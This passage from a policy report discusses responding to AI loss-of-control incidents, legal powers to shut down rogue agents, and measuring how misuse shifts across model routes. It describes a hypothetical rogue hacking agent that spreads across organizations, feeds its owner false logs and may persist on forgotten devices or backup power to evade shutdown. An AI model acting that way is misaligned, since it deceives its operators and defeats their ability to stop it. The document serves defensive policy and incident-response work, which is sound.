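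The FBI has some experience with step 6. In January 2025 it announced that it had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers. It did this under court warrants, using a command that made the malware remove itself. An agent might not have such a command, and an American warrant does not authorize police to clean computers in another country.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why responders must remove the AI system before they restore normal operations. Containment only stops the system from operating, so a copy that survives on a forgotten device can restart the incident when responders reconnect the network. He suggests restarting machines in a limited "safe mode" until somebody has checked them.

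He also says automatic circuit breakers can separate systems that have accidentally got into a runaway loop, much as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash. Against a system that resists, he prefers deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. An evader's agent may need both responses, because a breaker can act within seconds while officials are still finding out whose agent it is. His scheme doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, which responders failed to do in July.

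### Cutting the power, and who may order it

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully shut down a rogue AI agent fast enough today. They imagine a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model into a hacking agent and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, so officials would probably need a court order against the data centre. Even if the utility cut the electricity, backup generators could keep the agent running, as on-site power kept data centres running in two recent grid disconnections.

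Governments are considering stronger powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In November 2026, California and members of Congress proposed allowing emergency shutdowns, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that the proposals don't define what would trigger one.

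Vague emergency powers are themselves dangerous. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a law that had let the governor extend pandemic emergencies indefinitely, and how Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato wants AI laws to set such limits in advance. One workable trigger for emergency powers would be technical evidence from two independent bodies that an agent is spreading across organizations and that its operator can't or won't stop it. Officials could then act at once against named machines and accounts, and a judge would review the order within, say, 72 hours.

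### Measuring across routes

A regime can look successful because evaders have moved to where nobody counts their attempts. In a hypothetical example, evaders make 1,000 attempts in one year, and at first all of them get through. Hosted providers then start blocking 90% of the attempts that reach them.

| Route | Before | After blocking, if nobody switches | After blocking, if two-thirds of blocked attempts switch |
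|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Open weights | 300 | 300 | 660 |
| Private models | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total getting through | 1,000 | 460 | 820 |

The providers block 540 attempts and can truthfully report a 90% success rate. But if 360 of those attempts move to open weights and 180 stop, the total falls by only 18%. A regulator who looked only at the providers' reports would think the problem was nearly solved.

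The count can also understate the benefit of the blocking, because evaders may switch to weaker models. Suppose a successful attempt costs victims $10,000 through a hosted model, $6,000 through open weights and $50,000 through a private model built by a state. The blocking would then cut total losses by 25%, from $12.8 million to about $9.6 million. If better repair and recovery instead halved the loss from every attack, losses would fall to $6.4 million without any blocking. Halving every loss might cost far more than running the filters, but evaders couldn't escape its effect by changing models.

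Regulators can estimate the total number of attacks from two incomplete lists. If security firms know of 200 attacks, insurers know of 150, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimate is 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Large companies tend to have both insurance and security firms, so attacks on them are more likely to appear on both lists, and the true total is probably higher. Investigators should record the route in each case, or mark it "unknown".

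A regulator should also hire teams to try to beat the regime. It would give each team a budget and a harmless target, and let it choose any route within legal limits. If the regulator tested only hosted accounts, it would learn nothing about switching to other routes. A small exercise would give only a rough estimate. If 5 of 20 teams succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%, so one or two more or fewer successes the next year would be weak evidence of a real change.

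Bernardi and colleagues would have governments measure each new protection and then expand, change or drop it. These indicators would help:

| Indicator | What would be encouraging | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price of illicit access to a strong model | A higher price with fewer sales | Growing demand also raises prices |
| Time from a model's release to its first confirmed misuse | A longer gap | Investigators may simply be finding misuse later |
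| Repair time | Fewer systems still exposed 30 days after a repair is available | A good average can hide hospitals that never install it |
| Time from a break-in to warning the victim | Days instead of months | The figure leaves out victims whom nobody warns |
| Loss per attack | A lower median and fewer very large losses | Victims may hide losses or estimate them badly |

Regulators need more than one figure for losses. If 99 attacks cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million, the median loss is $10,000 but the average is about $1 million. Publishing only the median would hide the attack that caused nearly all the losses.
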